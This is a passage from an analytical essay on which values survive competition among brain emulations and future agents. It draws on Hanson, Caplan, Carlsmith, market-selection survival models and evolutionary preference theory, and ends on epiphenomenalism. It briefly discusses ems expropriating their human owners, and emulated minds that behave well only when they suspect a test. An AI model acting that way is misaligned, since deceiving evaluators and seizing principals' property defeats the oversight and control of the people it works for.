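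The economist Bryan Caplan made a related point in a 2016 Econlib critique of Hanson's book *The Age of Em*. Hanson describes humans in the em era as marginal, living on their investments far from the em cities. Caplan replies that nobody would call foragers and subsistence farmers marginal if they owned 90 percent of the industrial world's financial assets and housing. In his view, ems would outnumber the human owners, but the owners would be "fabulously wealthy and ultimately in charge". He adds that the ems would dominate them no more than ordinary employees dominate shareholders.

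If Caplan is right about who owns what, selection acts differently on workers and owners. Among workers, it favors whoever does the job most cheaply. Caplan suspects that most ems would be copies of the most robot-like people available, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life. Among owners, it favors those who reinvest the most. An owner's love of music has no effect on what her ems produce, and it doesn't reduce her reinvestment if she puts off going to concerts. A taste could therefore survive among owners long after competition had removed it from the workforce, although workers would make up nearly all the minds in the economy.

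The owners also have to keep their property. Hanson hopes that they will, because ems would depend on the same laws and financial system as the owners, just as workers today share these with retirees and do not kill them for their savings. Caplan replies that ems would live through millennia in one human year. He calculates that if each generation of ems had a 0.5 percent chance of expropriating the humans, the chance would be around 40 percent per human year, and humans would have less than a 1 percent chance of keeping their property for ten years. This calculation assumes the same independent risk in every generation, but a generation that inherits stable institutions may be much less likely to overturn them. Caplan himself expects owners to select docile ems, which would pose no serious threat.

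Labor is also harder to separate from values in ems than in this picture. An em has all of a person's wants, which compete with its owner's wishes for its attention. Carlsmith also has doubts about how cleanly a mind's values can be separated from its ability to pursue them.

### Agents that burn what they gather

Carlsmith thinks that Shulman's Locusts might win after all, because they can do things that no other agent would want to copy. A Locust could burn a galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner. An agent that wants to fill galaxies with happy people, or with paperclips, would not want to do this because it needs the galaxy.

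In a simple model, two powers each own half of a galaxy and compete for a second galaxy by burning some of what they own. Each gets a share of the second galaxy equal to its share of everything burned. If both want to own as much as possible at the end, each burns half of its holding and finishes with three quarters of a galaxy. If they had agreed to burn nothing and split the second galaxy evenly, each would have a whole galaxy. If one of them is a Locust that cares only about taking new territory, it burns everything it has. The other power's best response is to burn about 0.21 of a galaxy, which leaves it with 0.59 of a galaxy and the Locust with 0.71.

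Two powers that had plans for the galaxies would gain from a treaty, and Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that advanced civilizations could make one. A Locust has no reason to sign, because it does not regard the burning as a waste. He therefore distinguishes this problem from the races to the bottom that Alexander describes, in which everyone would prefer to stop. He concludes that the best futures would probably require someone to prevent Locusts from arising or becoming powerful, and he worries that whoever had that much control could become a tyrant.

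The model may overstate the Locust's strength because it leaves only one galaxy to win. With thousands more ahead, a patient rival would burn nearly as much as the Locust did, because early territory helps it win more territory later. It would stop near the end, when burning was no longer worthwhile. This is Shulman's strategy, and how much it leaves to enjoy depends on how much the rival must burn to compete.

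If speed decides the race, the returns on extra energy diminish quickly. Taking a probe from 99 to 99.9 percent of the speed of light requires about 3.5 times as much energy and gets it there 0.9 percent sooner. Reaching 99.99 percent more than triples the energy again and saves another 0.09 percent. Using more resources to send more probes, or armed escorts for them, might give a larger advantage.

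The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that a settled galaxy is much easier to defend than to attack. Rob Wiblin of the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours presented Millidge's analysis of intergalactic war in June 2026. Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) discusses invasion ships. Attackers can use equipment at home to accelerate a ship, but it has to carry its own braking fuel because nobody at the destination will help it stop. The launch has to accelerate that fuel too. For a ship traveling at half the speed of light, with exhaust at a tenth of the speed of light, the rocket equation gives 242 kilograms of braking fuel for every kilogram that arrives. If the ship travels at 90 percent of the speed of light, the figure is about 2.5 million kilograms.

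Peaceful probes also have to brake, so this helps the Eudaimonians keep the galaxies they have reached but not win empty ones. If a small part of a galaxy's resources is enough to defend it, its owners can spend the rest on happy lives without losing everything to a Locust. The analysis relies on known physics and is mostly about capturing territory. A power that could destroy a galaxy without capturing it might still get its way by threatening to do so.

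### Strategies that some agents cannot copy

An agent's values can affect whether others believe its threats, which is a problem for strategy-stealing. Suppose A and B compete and at most one can win. A values its own victory at 3, B's victory at 2, and a disaster that ruins both at 0. B values its own victory at 3 and every other outcome at 0. A moves first. It can surrender, wait, or launch an attack that gives it a 60 percent chance of winning and otherwise causes the disaster. If A waits, B has the same three options, and if both wait, each has a 50 percent chance of winning.

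B would attack if it got the chance, because attacking gives it a 60 percent chance of 3, which is worth 1.8, while waiting is worth only 1.5. A can therefore expect 1.8 from attacking, 1.2 from waiting and 2 from surrendering, so it surrenders. A has the same moves as B but loses because it cares what happens to the world if B wins. This can't happen in tic-tac-toe, because whatever is bad for one player is good for the other.

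Moral limits can have a similar effect. An agent that refuses to lie, steal or kill has fewer strategies than one that will do anything. Carlsmith also considers agents that have no strict rules but see the winning strategy as bad in itself. For example, anxious ems might be slightly cheaper to run than contented ones. An owner who wants a happy universe could run anxious workers until the competition was over, but she would count their suffering as a loss. If she pays 1 more per round for contented workers, she falls behind a ruthless owner, as the daydreamers of line B fell behind A. An agent might also have something fragile to protect, such as biological humans, or might lose time by thinking carefully about whether its plans are right.

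Carlsmith admits that it is a little unfair to choose an agent's competitor after seeing the agent's weakness. No set of values is likely to be as competitive as every other imaginable set. The relevant rivals are the ones that actually exist, and many of them might have scruples and dependents too.

Scruples may also be an advantage. In *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), Millidge argues that kindness, loyalty and anger at cheats exist because competition produced them. People who cooperate can defeat people who don't, but a group of cooperators has to be able to detect and punish anyone who exploits it. Millidge thinks that competing AI systems might evolve similar values for the same reason. This depends on the agents having roughly equal power, gains from trade, and good enough communication to make agreements. They also have to meet repeatedly and remember who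 cheated, since an agent that will never see a partner again has little to lose by cheating.

Some of these conditions might not last. An agent stronger than all the others combined does not need to cooperate. If agents could read each other's minds, they might cooperate perfectly without needing honesty or a sense of fairness, and Millidge accepts that many human values could then disappear. Agents with enough computing power might also work out exactly when cheating would benefit them, and would not need a general rule against it.

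In Christiano's argument, patience would preserve any distant aim, including a monstrous one, whereas in Millidge's, competition among equals would preserve a tendency to cooperate with other equals, whatever they use their gains for. How people have treated weaker species suggests that this tendency does not reliably extend to those who have nothing to offer in return.

### The cost of keeping successors' values stable

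An agent that postpones getting what it wants has to make sure that whoever finally spends the resources still wants the same thing. This can mean giving up money or knowledge. Some people give to charity while young because they fear they will care less later, and some religious people avoid ideas that might weaken their faith. An agent that didn't mind what its successors wanted could invest the money and learn whatever was useful.

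Ems could copy themselves exactly, but the copies would go on to have different experiences, which might change their values. Keeping the same values would be harder still if ems wanted to improve themselves. A copy can be checked against the original, but a mind with a new and better design has no original to compare it with, so this check cannot show whether it will have the old values. Empires faced a similar problem when their colonies grew powerful and broke away. An agent willing to try new designs without checking them might gain a large lead over a careful one.

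The daydream example helps show when keeping values stable is worth the expense. Suppose a careful line spends 1 per worker each round to prevent its values from changing, which raises the cost of running a worker to 81, so the line grows at the same rate as B. A careless line spends only 80 per worker, but some of its workers change their aims each round. The careless line will always have more workers, but if more than about 1.2 percent of them change their aims each round, the careful line will have more workers who still want what their founder wanted. The expense is then worthwhile for any agent with a particular aim, but never for one that only wants powerful successors and does not mind what they do with the power. This is one way selection could affect agents differently depending on their values, even if all of them are perfectly patient.

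A line that changes constantly has no stable values to pass on, so selection probably favors some intermediate amount of care over carelessness. It probably favors less care where there are unclaimed resources to grab or new kinds of mind to try. Copying also reduces the effort of care per copy, because the effort of checking a design is spread over all the copies, like the cost of training in Hanson's formula for wages. Watching for later changes still takes the same effort for each copy.

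### Patient people with other aims

Christiano drew an optimistic conclusion from his argument. If patient agents win, the future will reflect what people want for the long run, which he thinks resembles the moral views they state in public more than their everyday selfishness. He guessed that this future might be about 10 times worse than one shaped by his own values, but probably not 1,000 times worse.

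Crawford objects that fanatics care about the distant future too. He models the competition with the replicator equation, in which a group's share of the population grows at a rate equal to the difference between its own growth rate and the average:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄).

Here xᵢ is the share of group i, fᵢ is how fast it spreads, and f̄ is the average over everyone. Crawford first supposes that 1 percent of people are patient and have values like Christiano's, and that they spread at a rate of 1.5 while everyone else spreads at a rate of 1. After ten steps, they make up about 60 percent of the population. He then adds a group of fanatics who start at only 0.2 percent but spread at a rate of 1.8. The patient group now peaks at just over 20 percent. By the twentieth step, it is back to about 1 percent, and the fanatics make up nearly 99 percent.

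Crawford chose these rates for illustration, and he finds it implausible that any group would keep such an advantage permanently. The model still shows that patience alone does not decide which patient group wins. Fanatical movements have often spread quickly in frightening times, when people wanted a simple creed and a group to belong to. Fanaticism would be less of an advantage among ems if lines grew mainly by copying themselves rather than by converting each other.

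Crawford also doubts that patient people with good values would beat impatient ones. Someone who cares about billions of future lives has good reason to hesitate before doing anything drastic, because a mistake would be terrible and she may be wrong about what is valuable. A person who wants power for the next ten years has no such reason to hesitate, and may rebuild institutions to suit himself in ways that last for centuries. She could copy his strategy only by taking risks that her own values give her reason to avoid.

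## Economic models of which preferences survive

Long before anyone discussed ems, economists argued that firms survive competition because of what they do, whatever their motives. In the mid-twentieth century, critics of the standard theory of the firm complained that real managers lack the information and tools to work out how to maximize profit. Armen Alchian (1950) and Milton Friedman (1953) replied that this might not matter. As Blume and Easley (2008) recount in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, Friedman accepted that anything might guide a firm's decisions. If the decisions happen to match those of a well-informed profit maximizer, the firm prospers and acquires the resources to expand. Otherwise it loses resources and needs outside money to keep going. On this argument, economists can treat surviving firms as if they maximized profit.

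On this view, an owner who keeps costs low out of greed does no better than one who hates waste. Alchian was more cautious than Friedman. He pointed out that maximizing profit has no clear meaning when the future is uncertain, and that survival depends on making more profit than one's rivals. Tjalling Koopmans objected that if selection is the reason to believe in profit maximization, economists should build the theory on selection itself. Economists later did this for investors, and their models show which traits a market can select for or against.

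### The survival index

The standard model has a fixed number of investors who live forever. In each period, something uncertain happens, such as a good or bad harvest, and each investor receives some income. Markets are complete, meaning investors can buy a claim to consumption in any future period that pays only if a particular sequence of events has occurred. Two investors who disagree about the chance of a bad harvest can therefore always bet on it.

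Investors can differ in their discount factors, beliefs and payoff functions. An investor's discount factor β, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight they put on the next period relative to this one. Their beliefs are the probabilities they assign to possible sequences of events. Their payoff function u gives the satisfaction they get from consuming an amount c.

Investor i buys more of each claim until another unit is no longer worth its price. For a claim that pays in period t, this happens when

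βᵢᵗ × pᵢ × uᵢ′(cᵢ) = mᵢ × q.

Here pᵢ is the probability that the investor gives to the sequence of events, uᵢ′(cᵢ) is the satisfaction from one more unit of consumption, q is the price of the claim, and mᵢ is how much the investor values extra money at the start. Investor j faces the same price, so dividing one condition by the other removes it:

uᵢ′(cᵢ) ÷ uⱼ′(cⱼ) = (mᵢ ÷ mⱼ) × (βⱼ ÷ βᵢ)ᵗ × (pⱼ ÷ pᵢ).

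The next step is to take logarithms and divide by t. The term containing m is constant, so it fades to nothing as t grows. The discount factors contribute log βⱼ − log βᵢ. The last term compares the probabilities that the two investors gave to what actually happened, and over a long time it settles at Dᵢ − Dⱼ, where D measures the error in an investor's beliefs. The result is

(1/t) × log[uᵢ′(cᵢ) ÷ uⱼ′(cⱼ)] → sⱼ − sᵢ, where s = log β − D.

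D is the relative entropy of the true probabilities with respect to the investor's beliefs. It is the average per period of the logarithm of the true probability of what happens minus the logarithm of the probability the investor gave it. D is zero if the investor's beliefs are correct and positive otherwise. Blume and Easley call s the survival index.

If investor i has the lower index, the ratio of marginal satisfactions, uᵢ′(cᵢ)/uⱼ′(cⱼ), grows without limit. If the economy's total resources also have a ceiling, so does investor j's consumption, and uⱼ′(cⱼ) cannot fall to zero. The ratio can then grow without limit only if uᵢ′(cᵢ) does, which requires investor i's consumption to shrink toward zero.

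Alvaro Sandroni showed in 2000 that if investors are equally patient and some have correct beliefs, only investors with correct beliefs survive. Blume and Easley (2006) generalized this in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* They found that when markets are complete and total resources are bounded, discount factors and beliefs entirely determine who survives. The payoff function, which represents what an investor gets out of consuming, does not affect survival as long as it meets some mild conditions: more consumption is always better, each further unit adds less than the one before, and an extra unit becomes enormously valuable to someone who has almost nothing.

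### A worked example

Suppose that two investors have correct beliefs and start with equal consumption, but one has a discount factor of 0.96 and the other 0.95. If satisfaction is the logarithm of consumption, each investor spends a fraction of their wealth every period equal to one minus their discount factor, and saves the rest. The patient investor therefore spends 4 percent instead of 5, and the ratio of their consumption to the other's after t periods is (0.96 ÷ 0.95)ᵗ. After 100 periods, the patient investor consumes about 2.85 times as much.

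If both investors dislike risk more, the patient one still wins here, but more slowly. Economists measure this dislike by relative risk aversion, which describes how quickly an extra unit loses value as consumption rises. It is 1 for logarithmic payoffs. If it is 2, an extra unit is worth 1/c² at consumption c, and the ratio after 100 periods is only about 1.69. After 1,000 periods, the patient investor is ahead by about 35,000 to 1 with logarithmic payoffs and 188 to 1 with a relative risk aversion of 2.

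Patience can also make up for mistaken beliefs. The table compares three investors who bet on a fair coin.

| Investor | Discount factor | Believed chance of heads | Error of beliefs (D) | Survival index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate but less patient | 0.95 | 50% | 0 | −0.0513 |
| Patient, slightly wrong | 0.96 | 55% | 0.0050 | −0.0458 |
| Patient, further wrong | 0.96 | 60% | 0.0204 | −0.0612 |

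The investor who believes 55 percent drives out the other two. Market prices then converge to his beliefs and imply a 55 percent chance of heads indefinitely. A patient investor can be wrong by up to about 7 percentage points before the accurate investor's advantage outweighs the difference in patience.

The index therefore supports Christiano's claim that selection favors patience, and implies that it also favors accurate beliefs. The model has only one good to consume, but the reasoning extends to tastes in music if investors have logarithmic payoffs. Two equally patient owners might each spend 4 percent of their wealth on music, one on string quartet concerts and the other on techno clubs. If concerts cost more than clubs, the first owner hears less music for her money, but her wealth grows just as fast. The ems of Line D, who fell behind because they bought pleasures, would appear in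 this model as investors with a lower discount factor.

Investors with equal indexes can still have very unequal wealth at times. Suppose two equally patient investors with logarithmic payoffs bet on a fair coin. The first believes heads has a 40 percent chance, and the second believes 60 percent. They are equally wrong, so neither vanishes. But each head multiplies the ratio of the second investor's wealth to the first's by 1.5, and each tail divides it by 1.5. If they start with equal wealth, ten more heads than tails puts the second ahead by about 58 to 1. Over a long enough time, each will repeatedly own nearly everything. These swings come from betting on a disagreement about the coin, which people who differ only in their taste in music don't have.

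### When the payoff function matters

The proof assumed a ceiling on total resources, but an em economy might grow extremely fast. Blume and Easley also work out the case in which total resources grow steadily and each investor has constant relative risk aversion. Writing γ for risk aversion and g for the growth rate, the investor with the highest value of

log β − D − γg

comes to dominate. Suppose the investor with a discount factor of 0.96 has a risk aversion of 2, while the one with 0.95 has a risk aversion of 1. If the economy grows by more than about 1.05 percent per period, the less patient investor wins. The patient one expects to be much richer later, when extra consumption will add little to her satisfaction, so she spends more now. If growth is 2 percent, her consumption still rises by about 1.5 percent every period forever, although her share of the total shrinks toward zero.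 This is the milder of Bostrom's two ways to lose.

If both investors have the same risk aversion, the growth term cancels out. *Market Selection* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2009) examines this case more generally, for two investors who differ only in their beliefs. The investor with more accurate beliefs eventually dominates if either total resources or relative risk aversion has a ceiling. If neither has a ceiling, the less accurate investor can survive. This can happen when people become more risk-averse as they consume more, because two investors can then value an extra unit of consumption very differently while consuming nearly the same amount.

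Complete markets also matter, because an accurate investor profits from someone else's mistake by betting against it. Blume and Easley give an example in which this is impossible. Two equally patient investors can buy only one asset, which doubles their money. One knows this, while the other believes that it triples his money. Both have a risk aversion of one half, so the optimist saves more because he expects a higher return. The accurate investor's share of their joint wealth falls from a half to under 2 percent in ten periods. With a risk aversion of 1 (logarithmic utility), they would save equally, and with a higher risk aversion the optimist would save less.

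Coury and Sciubba (2009) show in *Belief Heterogeneity and Survival in Incomplete Markets* that when there are fewer assets than possible events, many different sets of beliefs can lead an investor to make the same trades. If she survives with one of these sets, she would also survive with the others. They also construct economies in which an investor who is mistaken and less patient survives and influences prices.

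Standard payoff functions also tie a person's dislike of gambles to their reluctance to let consumption vary over time. Recursive preferences allow the two to differ. In *Survival and long-run dynamics with heterogeneous beliefs under recursive preferences*, Borovička (2011) finds that investors with different beliefs can then coexist permanently under assumptions economists consider plausible. If risk aversion is high enough, optimists can end up with nearly all the wealth, because they hold risky assets, which earn the highest returns when most people dislike risk.

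The index also takes the probabilities of events as given, although what people expect can affect what happens. In an example from *Market Selection with an Endogenous State* (Norman, 2020), two investors each believe that a different outcome has a 60 percent chance, and whichever outcome the market currently expects does have a 60 percent chance. The beliefs of an investor who gets ahead early therefore tend to become correct. Norman also shows that when investors are equally patient and have logarithmic payoffs, their shares of consumption can follow the replicator equation that Crawford used for fanatics, with beliefs in place of groups.

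### Luck and large numbers

*Market selection in large economies* (Massari, 2019) gets a different result with a continuum of traders, in effect infinitely many. Attitudes to risk then affect who survives. Lucky traders with wrong beliefs can beat skilled traders with accurate ones, but prices still become accurate.

A bet can have a high average return and still ruin nearly everyone who makes it repeatedly. Suppose a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, and a correct bet doubles the stake while a wrong one loses it. A careful investor puts 60 percent of her wealth on heads and 40 percent on tails, so each toss multiplies her wealth by 1.2 if it lands heads and 0.8 if it lands tails. An overconfident investor puts 90 percent on heads and 10 percent on tails, so his wealth is multiplied by 1.8 or 0.2. His average return is 16 percent a round and hers is 4 percent. But after 100 tosses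 with 60 heads, she has about 7.5 times her original wealth and he has less than a trillionth of his.

If infinitely many overconfident investors each bet on a separate coin, a lucky few would become rich enough to keep the group's total wealth growing by 16 percent a round. Blume and Easley reply that real economies contain finitely many people. In any finite group, each overconfident investor eventually falls behind, and the group as a whole does too.

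Unlike these separate investors, the members of a line of ems could each bet on a separate coin, pool their winnings and divide them equally before the next round. A large line would then grow by close to 16 percent a round and overtake a careful line that also pooled its winnings. Selection could therefore favor boldness when copies face separate risks and share the results. This supports Hanson's prediction that successful ems would accept gambles that most of the copies lose. Boldness would still ruin a line if a single event could hit every copy at once.

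### Surviving firms that do not maximize profit

Even the original claim about firms has exceptions. Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner (1999) defined profit maximization under uncertainty as maximizing the expected value of dividends, with later dividends counting for less. In their model, as Blume and Easley report, a firm that does this will almost certainly fail at some point, while firms that follow other rules have some chance of surviving forever. Paying out cash to owners leaves a firm with less to cover a run of bad luck. If new firms follow sufficiently varied rules, then after a long time nearly all surviving firms will be ones that did not maximize profit.

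Alchian and Friedman were therefore too quick to equate surviving with maximizing profit, although the firms in Dutta and Radner's model still survive or fail because of what they do with their money. Investors' preferences likewise affect their survival only by changing how much they save or what they bet on. Blume and Easley compare this to biology, where selection acts on the traits an organism expresses rather than directly on its genes.

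### What the models leave out about ems

The investors in these models receive their income whether or not they work, so a preference for leisure cannot affect them. They also cost nothing to keep alive, so an investor continues to exist even as its consumption shrinks toward zero, whereas an em stops running when it cannot pay for its hardware. A small disadvantage could therefore eliminate an em much sooner than the survival index suggests.

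The investors also cannot copy themselves, so the index applies to the owners in an em economy but not to workers who own nothing. The number of such workers depends on the same things as in the example of the four lines.

The models also hold each investor's preferences fixed, but owners of ems might be able to edit the ems' preferences. An owner could then make an em patient regardless of its other tastes, so selection for patience would no longer spread the musical tastes that patient people happen to have.

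Finally, the investors trade in an impersonal market, where nobody cares who is on the other side. But in employment, lending and partnership, people can respond to what they think the other person wants.

### Preferences that other people can see

In 1992 Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari proposed a way to study which preferences survive, now known as the indirect evolutionary approach. It assumes that people do what best satisfies their preferences, that their actions determine how much they earn, and that preferences leading to higher earnings become more common. "Earnings" means material payoff, such as money, offspring or anything else that helps a preference spread. A person can have preferences that depart from earnings, such as a hatred of cheats, and still earn more than somebody who cares only about earnings.

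Alger and Weibull (2018) survey this research in *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation* and ask when selection favors people who care only about their own material payoff. It does so either when each person's payoff depends only on their own choices, or when people interact in a large, well-mixed population and cannot observe each other's preferences. In both cases, though, selection works only against preferences that lead to different behavior.

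The following example, which uses a model by Helmut Bester and Werner Güth, shows how much observation can matter. Two partners choose how much effort to put into a project. One who contributes x while the other contributes y earns

3x − x² + xy/2.

The last term means that each partner's effort makes the other's more productive. Two self-interested partners each contribute 2 and earn 4.

Now suppose one partner is an altruist who values each unit her partner earns a third as much as a unit of her own. If he thinks she is self-interested, he contributes 2. She contributes about 2.17 and earns 3.97, so her altruism slightly lowers her earnings. If he can see that she is an altruist, he expects her to contribute more and raises his own contribution to about 2.05. She then contributes 2.18 and earns 4.02. He earns more, 4.18, but nearly everyone else in the population earns 4, so she does better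 than average and her type spreads.

*Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2021) summarizes the general principle that a preference others can see affects its holder's earnings in two ways. It directly changes her choices, which lowers her earnings, but it also changes how others react, which can more than make up for the loss. In the example, the direct effect is a loss of 0.03, and her partner's response turns it into a net gain of 0.02. If the partners' efforts interfered with each other, the same reasoning would favor some spite.

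### Efficient and aggressive populations

Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya (2007) studied symmetric two-player games with finitely many moves. According to Alger and Weibull, the three found that when players can see each other's preferences, a population can be stable only if its members earn the most they could by all acting alike. When players cannot see preferences, the members of a stable population behave as self-interested people would.

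In a prisoner's dilemma, selection can favor a preference for cooperation only if the preference changes behavior. Suppose two people earn 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater earns 4 and the other earns 0. Self-interested people always cheat. Now suppose a few people come to value mutual cooperation at 7, more than the 4 they could get by cheating a cooperator. If they can recognize each other, they cooperate among themselves and cheat everyone else. When they make up 5 percent of the population, they earn 1.05 on average while the others earn 1. If they can't recognize each other, they expect almost everyone they meet to cheat, so they cheat too. They still want to cooperate, but they earn the same as everyone else, so selection doesn't favor them.

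Competition can also favor aggression when people can see each other's preferences. In one example, two people want the same prize. If one fights and the other yields, the fighter earns 4 and the other gets nothing. They earn 2 each if both yield and lose 1 each if both fight. Self-interested people who meet each other fight two thirds of the time and earn two thirds on average. They yield to anyone they can see will always fight, so such a bully earns nearly 4 on average while bullies are rare. Abhijit Banerjee and Weibull showed in 1995 that bullies can coexist stably with self-interested people. With these payoffs, bullies spread until they make up 10 out of 13 people. Everyone then earns 2/13 on average, less than a quarter of what self-interested people earned before the bullies arrived.

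That result assumes that everyone either always fights, always yields, or is self-interested. Dekel and colleagues' result implies that such an unproductive mix would not last if a wider range of preferences were possible, because people who recognized each other and shared the prize could invade it.

The bully's advantage comes from commitment, which the economist Thomas Schelling had analyzed in 1960. A threat or promise works better if the person making it cannot back out later. Robert Frank argued in the 1980s that emotions can prevent people from backing out. Someone who would feel terrible about cheating can be trusted with money when nobody is watching, and someone who gets furious when cheated makes a poor target, even if taking revenge would leave them worse off. These emotions benefit the people who have them only if others can detect them at least some of the time. If faked emotions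 are hard to tell from real ones, Frank expected a mixture of honest and dishonest people, because careful checking is worthwhile only when there are enough cheats.

*Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2020) emphasizes this weakness. A mimic who seems to want cooperation, but cheats those who cooperate with him, gets the benefits of the preference without having to cooperate himself. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a mimic earns 4 from every cooperator he fools and 1 from every one who catches him. Honest cooperators earn 2 with each other, so he does worse than they do only if they catch him more than two thirds of the time.

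Cooperation can survive without detection if cooperators mostly meet other cooperators. Suppose a few people in a population of cheats always cooperate. They earn 2 when they meet each other and nothing otherwise, so they do better than the cheats if more than half of their meetings are with other cooperators. Alger and Weibull report that this kind of sorting favors people who care partly about doing what would be best if everyone did the same. Ems could sort themselves very thoroughly, because a firm could consist entirely of copies of one person. The results are less predictable when people choose their partners by their preferences. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) finds that neither selfish preferences nor preferences for efficient outcomes always prevail.

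### Inspecting an emulated mind

People usually have to rely on words, faces and reputations to guess what others want. An em's owner would have much better evidence. Even if nobody could read an em's values from its file, the owner could load a copy, offer it a bribe, record its response and erase it. The owner could then repeat the test from the same saved state with a larger bribe or a smaller risk of getting caught. Each new copy would remember none of the earlier trials, so it could not learn from them how to recognize a test. The results would also apply to all other copies made from that file, at least until their experiences changed them, so testing would add little to the cost of each copy.

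Such tests would make the ems' situation more like the models in which people can see each other's preferences. An em that kept its promises could prove it and get work that requires trust. Honesty might then be an advantage even in jobs where nobody could check the results. A mimic would have to pass every variation of the test, so the two-thirds threshold might be easy to reach. But ems would know that owners run such tests, and a dishonest em could behave well whenever it suspected it was being tested. If it always suspected a test, it would always behave well, and its owner would have little reason to care about its motives.

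Other commitments would be worth less to ems (emulated human brains). A worker who angrily refuses low wages can sometimes get a better offer from an employer who has nobody else. In the models, a visible preference like this changes the other side's behavior because the two have to deal with each other. But an owner who can copy another equally good worker does that instead, so visible pride is then more likely to lose an em the job than to raise its pay.

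Inspection would also usually be one-sided. An owner could run trials to find the lowest wage an em would accept and offer exactly that, while the em could not run copies of its owner to find out how much more the owner would pay. The em also could not test the owner's promise of a holiday after the project. An owner who was also an em could offer a copy of itself for testing, which might make it easier to hire workers who wanted assurance. Selection might then favor trustworthiness among owners too, if trusted owners paid less for the same work.

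An owner who gave a copy a free evening would also learn whether it preferred quartets or techno. That alone would not affect the em's success, because the owner does best by making the same offer to both kinds of worker. In the effort game, the partner responded to altruism because he could use it to predict how hard the altruist would work. A taste in music doesn't help with such predictions unless it happens to correlate with some trait that matters.

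Market competition might accidentally select against values that do not affect output. If most ems (brain emulations) were copies of a few hundred people, and the quartet lovers among those people happened to quit often, owners might avoid quartet lovers in general. Better tests would weaken this effect, since an owner who could directly measure how often an em quits would not need to consider its taste in music. Owners might also dislike quartets and pay to avoid ems who love them, as some employers pay to discriminate.

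A taste could even help the people who share it by letting them recognize each other. Alger and Weibull mention work by Arthur Robson, who showed in 1990 that a few individuals can invade a population of cheats if they have a "secret handshake" and cooperate only with those who give it. A love of string quartets would work as well as any other signal if outsiders could not fake it. If quartet lovers made up 5 percent of the ems in the prisoner's dilemma and cooperated only with each other, they would earn 1.05 on average and everyone else would earn 1. Their taste would spread without making anyone a better worker, but it would lose this advantage once techno lovers learned to pass as quartet lovers.

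An owner can use trials to tell two ems apart only if the ems act differently in some situation the owner thinks to try. If one enjoys its work and the other feels nothing, but both give the same answers and make the same choices in every trial, the owner has no basis for paying them differently.

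## Whether selection could remove conscious experience

An em that feels nothing might outcompete one that enjoys its work, even if their owner cannot tell them apart, because whatever produces the enjoyment may use computing time. The effect of selection on conscious experience, meaning what it feels like to be a particular mind, therefore depends on how experience relates to the processing that does the work.

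Experience may cause behavior, as people assume when they say they took an aspirin because their head hurt. If it does, selection can act on it as on any other cause of good or bad work. Selection would favor enjoyment that made an em persist with difficult problems and work against boredom that made an em careless.

Conscious experience may have no effects, yet always accompany certain kinds of processing. It would then use no electricity of its own, since using electricity is a physical effect. Competition could remove the experience only by removing the processing, so the experience would last as long as the processing was worth its cost.

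A cheaper design might also do the same work without conscious experience, even if experience affects what people do. Pain may well make people pull their hands out of a fire, but a heat sensor connected to a motor can pull back a robot's arm, presumably without pain. Competition would then remove experience as an avoidable running cost.

Godfrey-Smith's *Gradualism and the Evolution of Experience* (2021) describes a view, popular in the late twentieth century, that experience is just cognition from the inside, or what it feels like to be a system that perceives, remembers and controls its behavior. If this view is right, engineers could change what an em's experience was like, but they could not remove it altogether and keep those abilities.

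### Feelings that do nothing

Epiphenomenalism is the view that events in the brain cause mental events, but mental events have no physical effects (*Epiphenomenalism*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). In 1874, T. H. Huxley compared consciousness to a locomotive's steam whistle, which the engine sounds but which does nothing to drive the engine. According to *William James's Objection to Epiphenomenalism* (Klein, 2019), the view attracted physiologists who wanted to explain even voluntary action as a mechanical reflex.

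In *Epiphenomenal Qualia* (1982), the philosopher Frank Jackson defended the narrower claim that the felt qualities of experience, or qualia, have no physical effects. He argued that qualia are not physical because a scientist who had learned every physical fact about color vision in a black-and-white room would still learn something new when she first saw red. Jackson later rejected this argument, as he explains in *Postscript on Qualia*, but his account of how qualia could exist without physical effects does not depend on it.

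Jackson argues that one process in the brain might cause both pain and the cry that follows it, even though it seems obvious that the pain causes the cry. He compares this to a Western, in which the image of one actor's fist seems to knock back the image of another actor's head, but the projector and film produce both images.

A later version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article points out that if pain has no physical effects, then either pain does not cause the belief that one is in pain, or that belief has no physical effects either. Likewise, an em's enjoyment of drafting contracts would not cause its report that it enjoys drafting them.

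Jackson argues that a report of feeling could still be good evidence for it. Someone who reads a football result in one newspaper can infer that a rival paper printed it too, even though neither copied the other, because both sent reporters to the match. Behavior can likewise indicate feeling if one kind of brain process produces both. If an em had an unusual design, we would have less reason to think that the process behind its reports also produced feeling.

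### Why burning hurts

William James made the best-known objection to this view in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890, reproduced by Classics in the History of Psychology). He argues that a simple nervous system does a few things reliably, while a large brain can respond to very slight changes in its surroundings but is unstable as a result. He compares the large brain's behavior to throws of dice and suggests that consciousness loads the dice in favor of the animal's interests. As evidence, he says that experience is most intense when people hesitate, for example before a dangerous leap, and fades when they act out of habit.

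If James is right, ems in routine jobs might need little experience, while ems facing unfamiliar choices would need more. But an epiphenomenalist can accept the same evidence, because a hesitating brain works differently from one following a habit, and intense experience might merely accompany the extra work.

James's more famous argument is about pleasure and pain. Starvation, suffocation, burns and working when exhausted are unpleasant, while eating when hungry and resting when tired are pleasant. Natural selection can explain this if feelings affect behavior. An animal that enjoyed suffocating enough to put its head underwater would drown in four or five minutes. If feelings had no effect on behavior, James sees no reason why burning couldn't feel delightful and breathing agonizing. He admits exceptions, such as the pleasure of drunkenness, but thinks they involve experiences that are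 either not vital or not universal.

Jackson replies that evolution also produces by-products. A polar bear's heavy coat slows it down, but a coat that is warm enough has to be heavy, and the warmth is worth the loss of speed. Qualia could likewise be by-products of brain processes that help animals survive.

The by-product reply explains how useless experience could have evolved, but not why the experience fits the animal's needs. A warmer coat weighs more because of how fur works, but nobody knows a comparable reason why the process that makes an animal avoid fire should feel bad. Mørch (*The Evolutionary Argument for Phenomenal Powers*) therefore thinks that the reply defeats Karl Popper's simpler argument, that a useless mind could not have evolved, but not James's.

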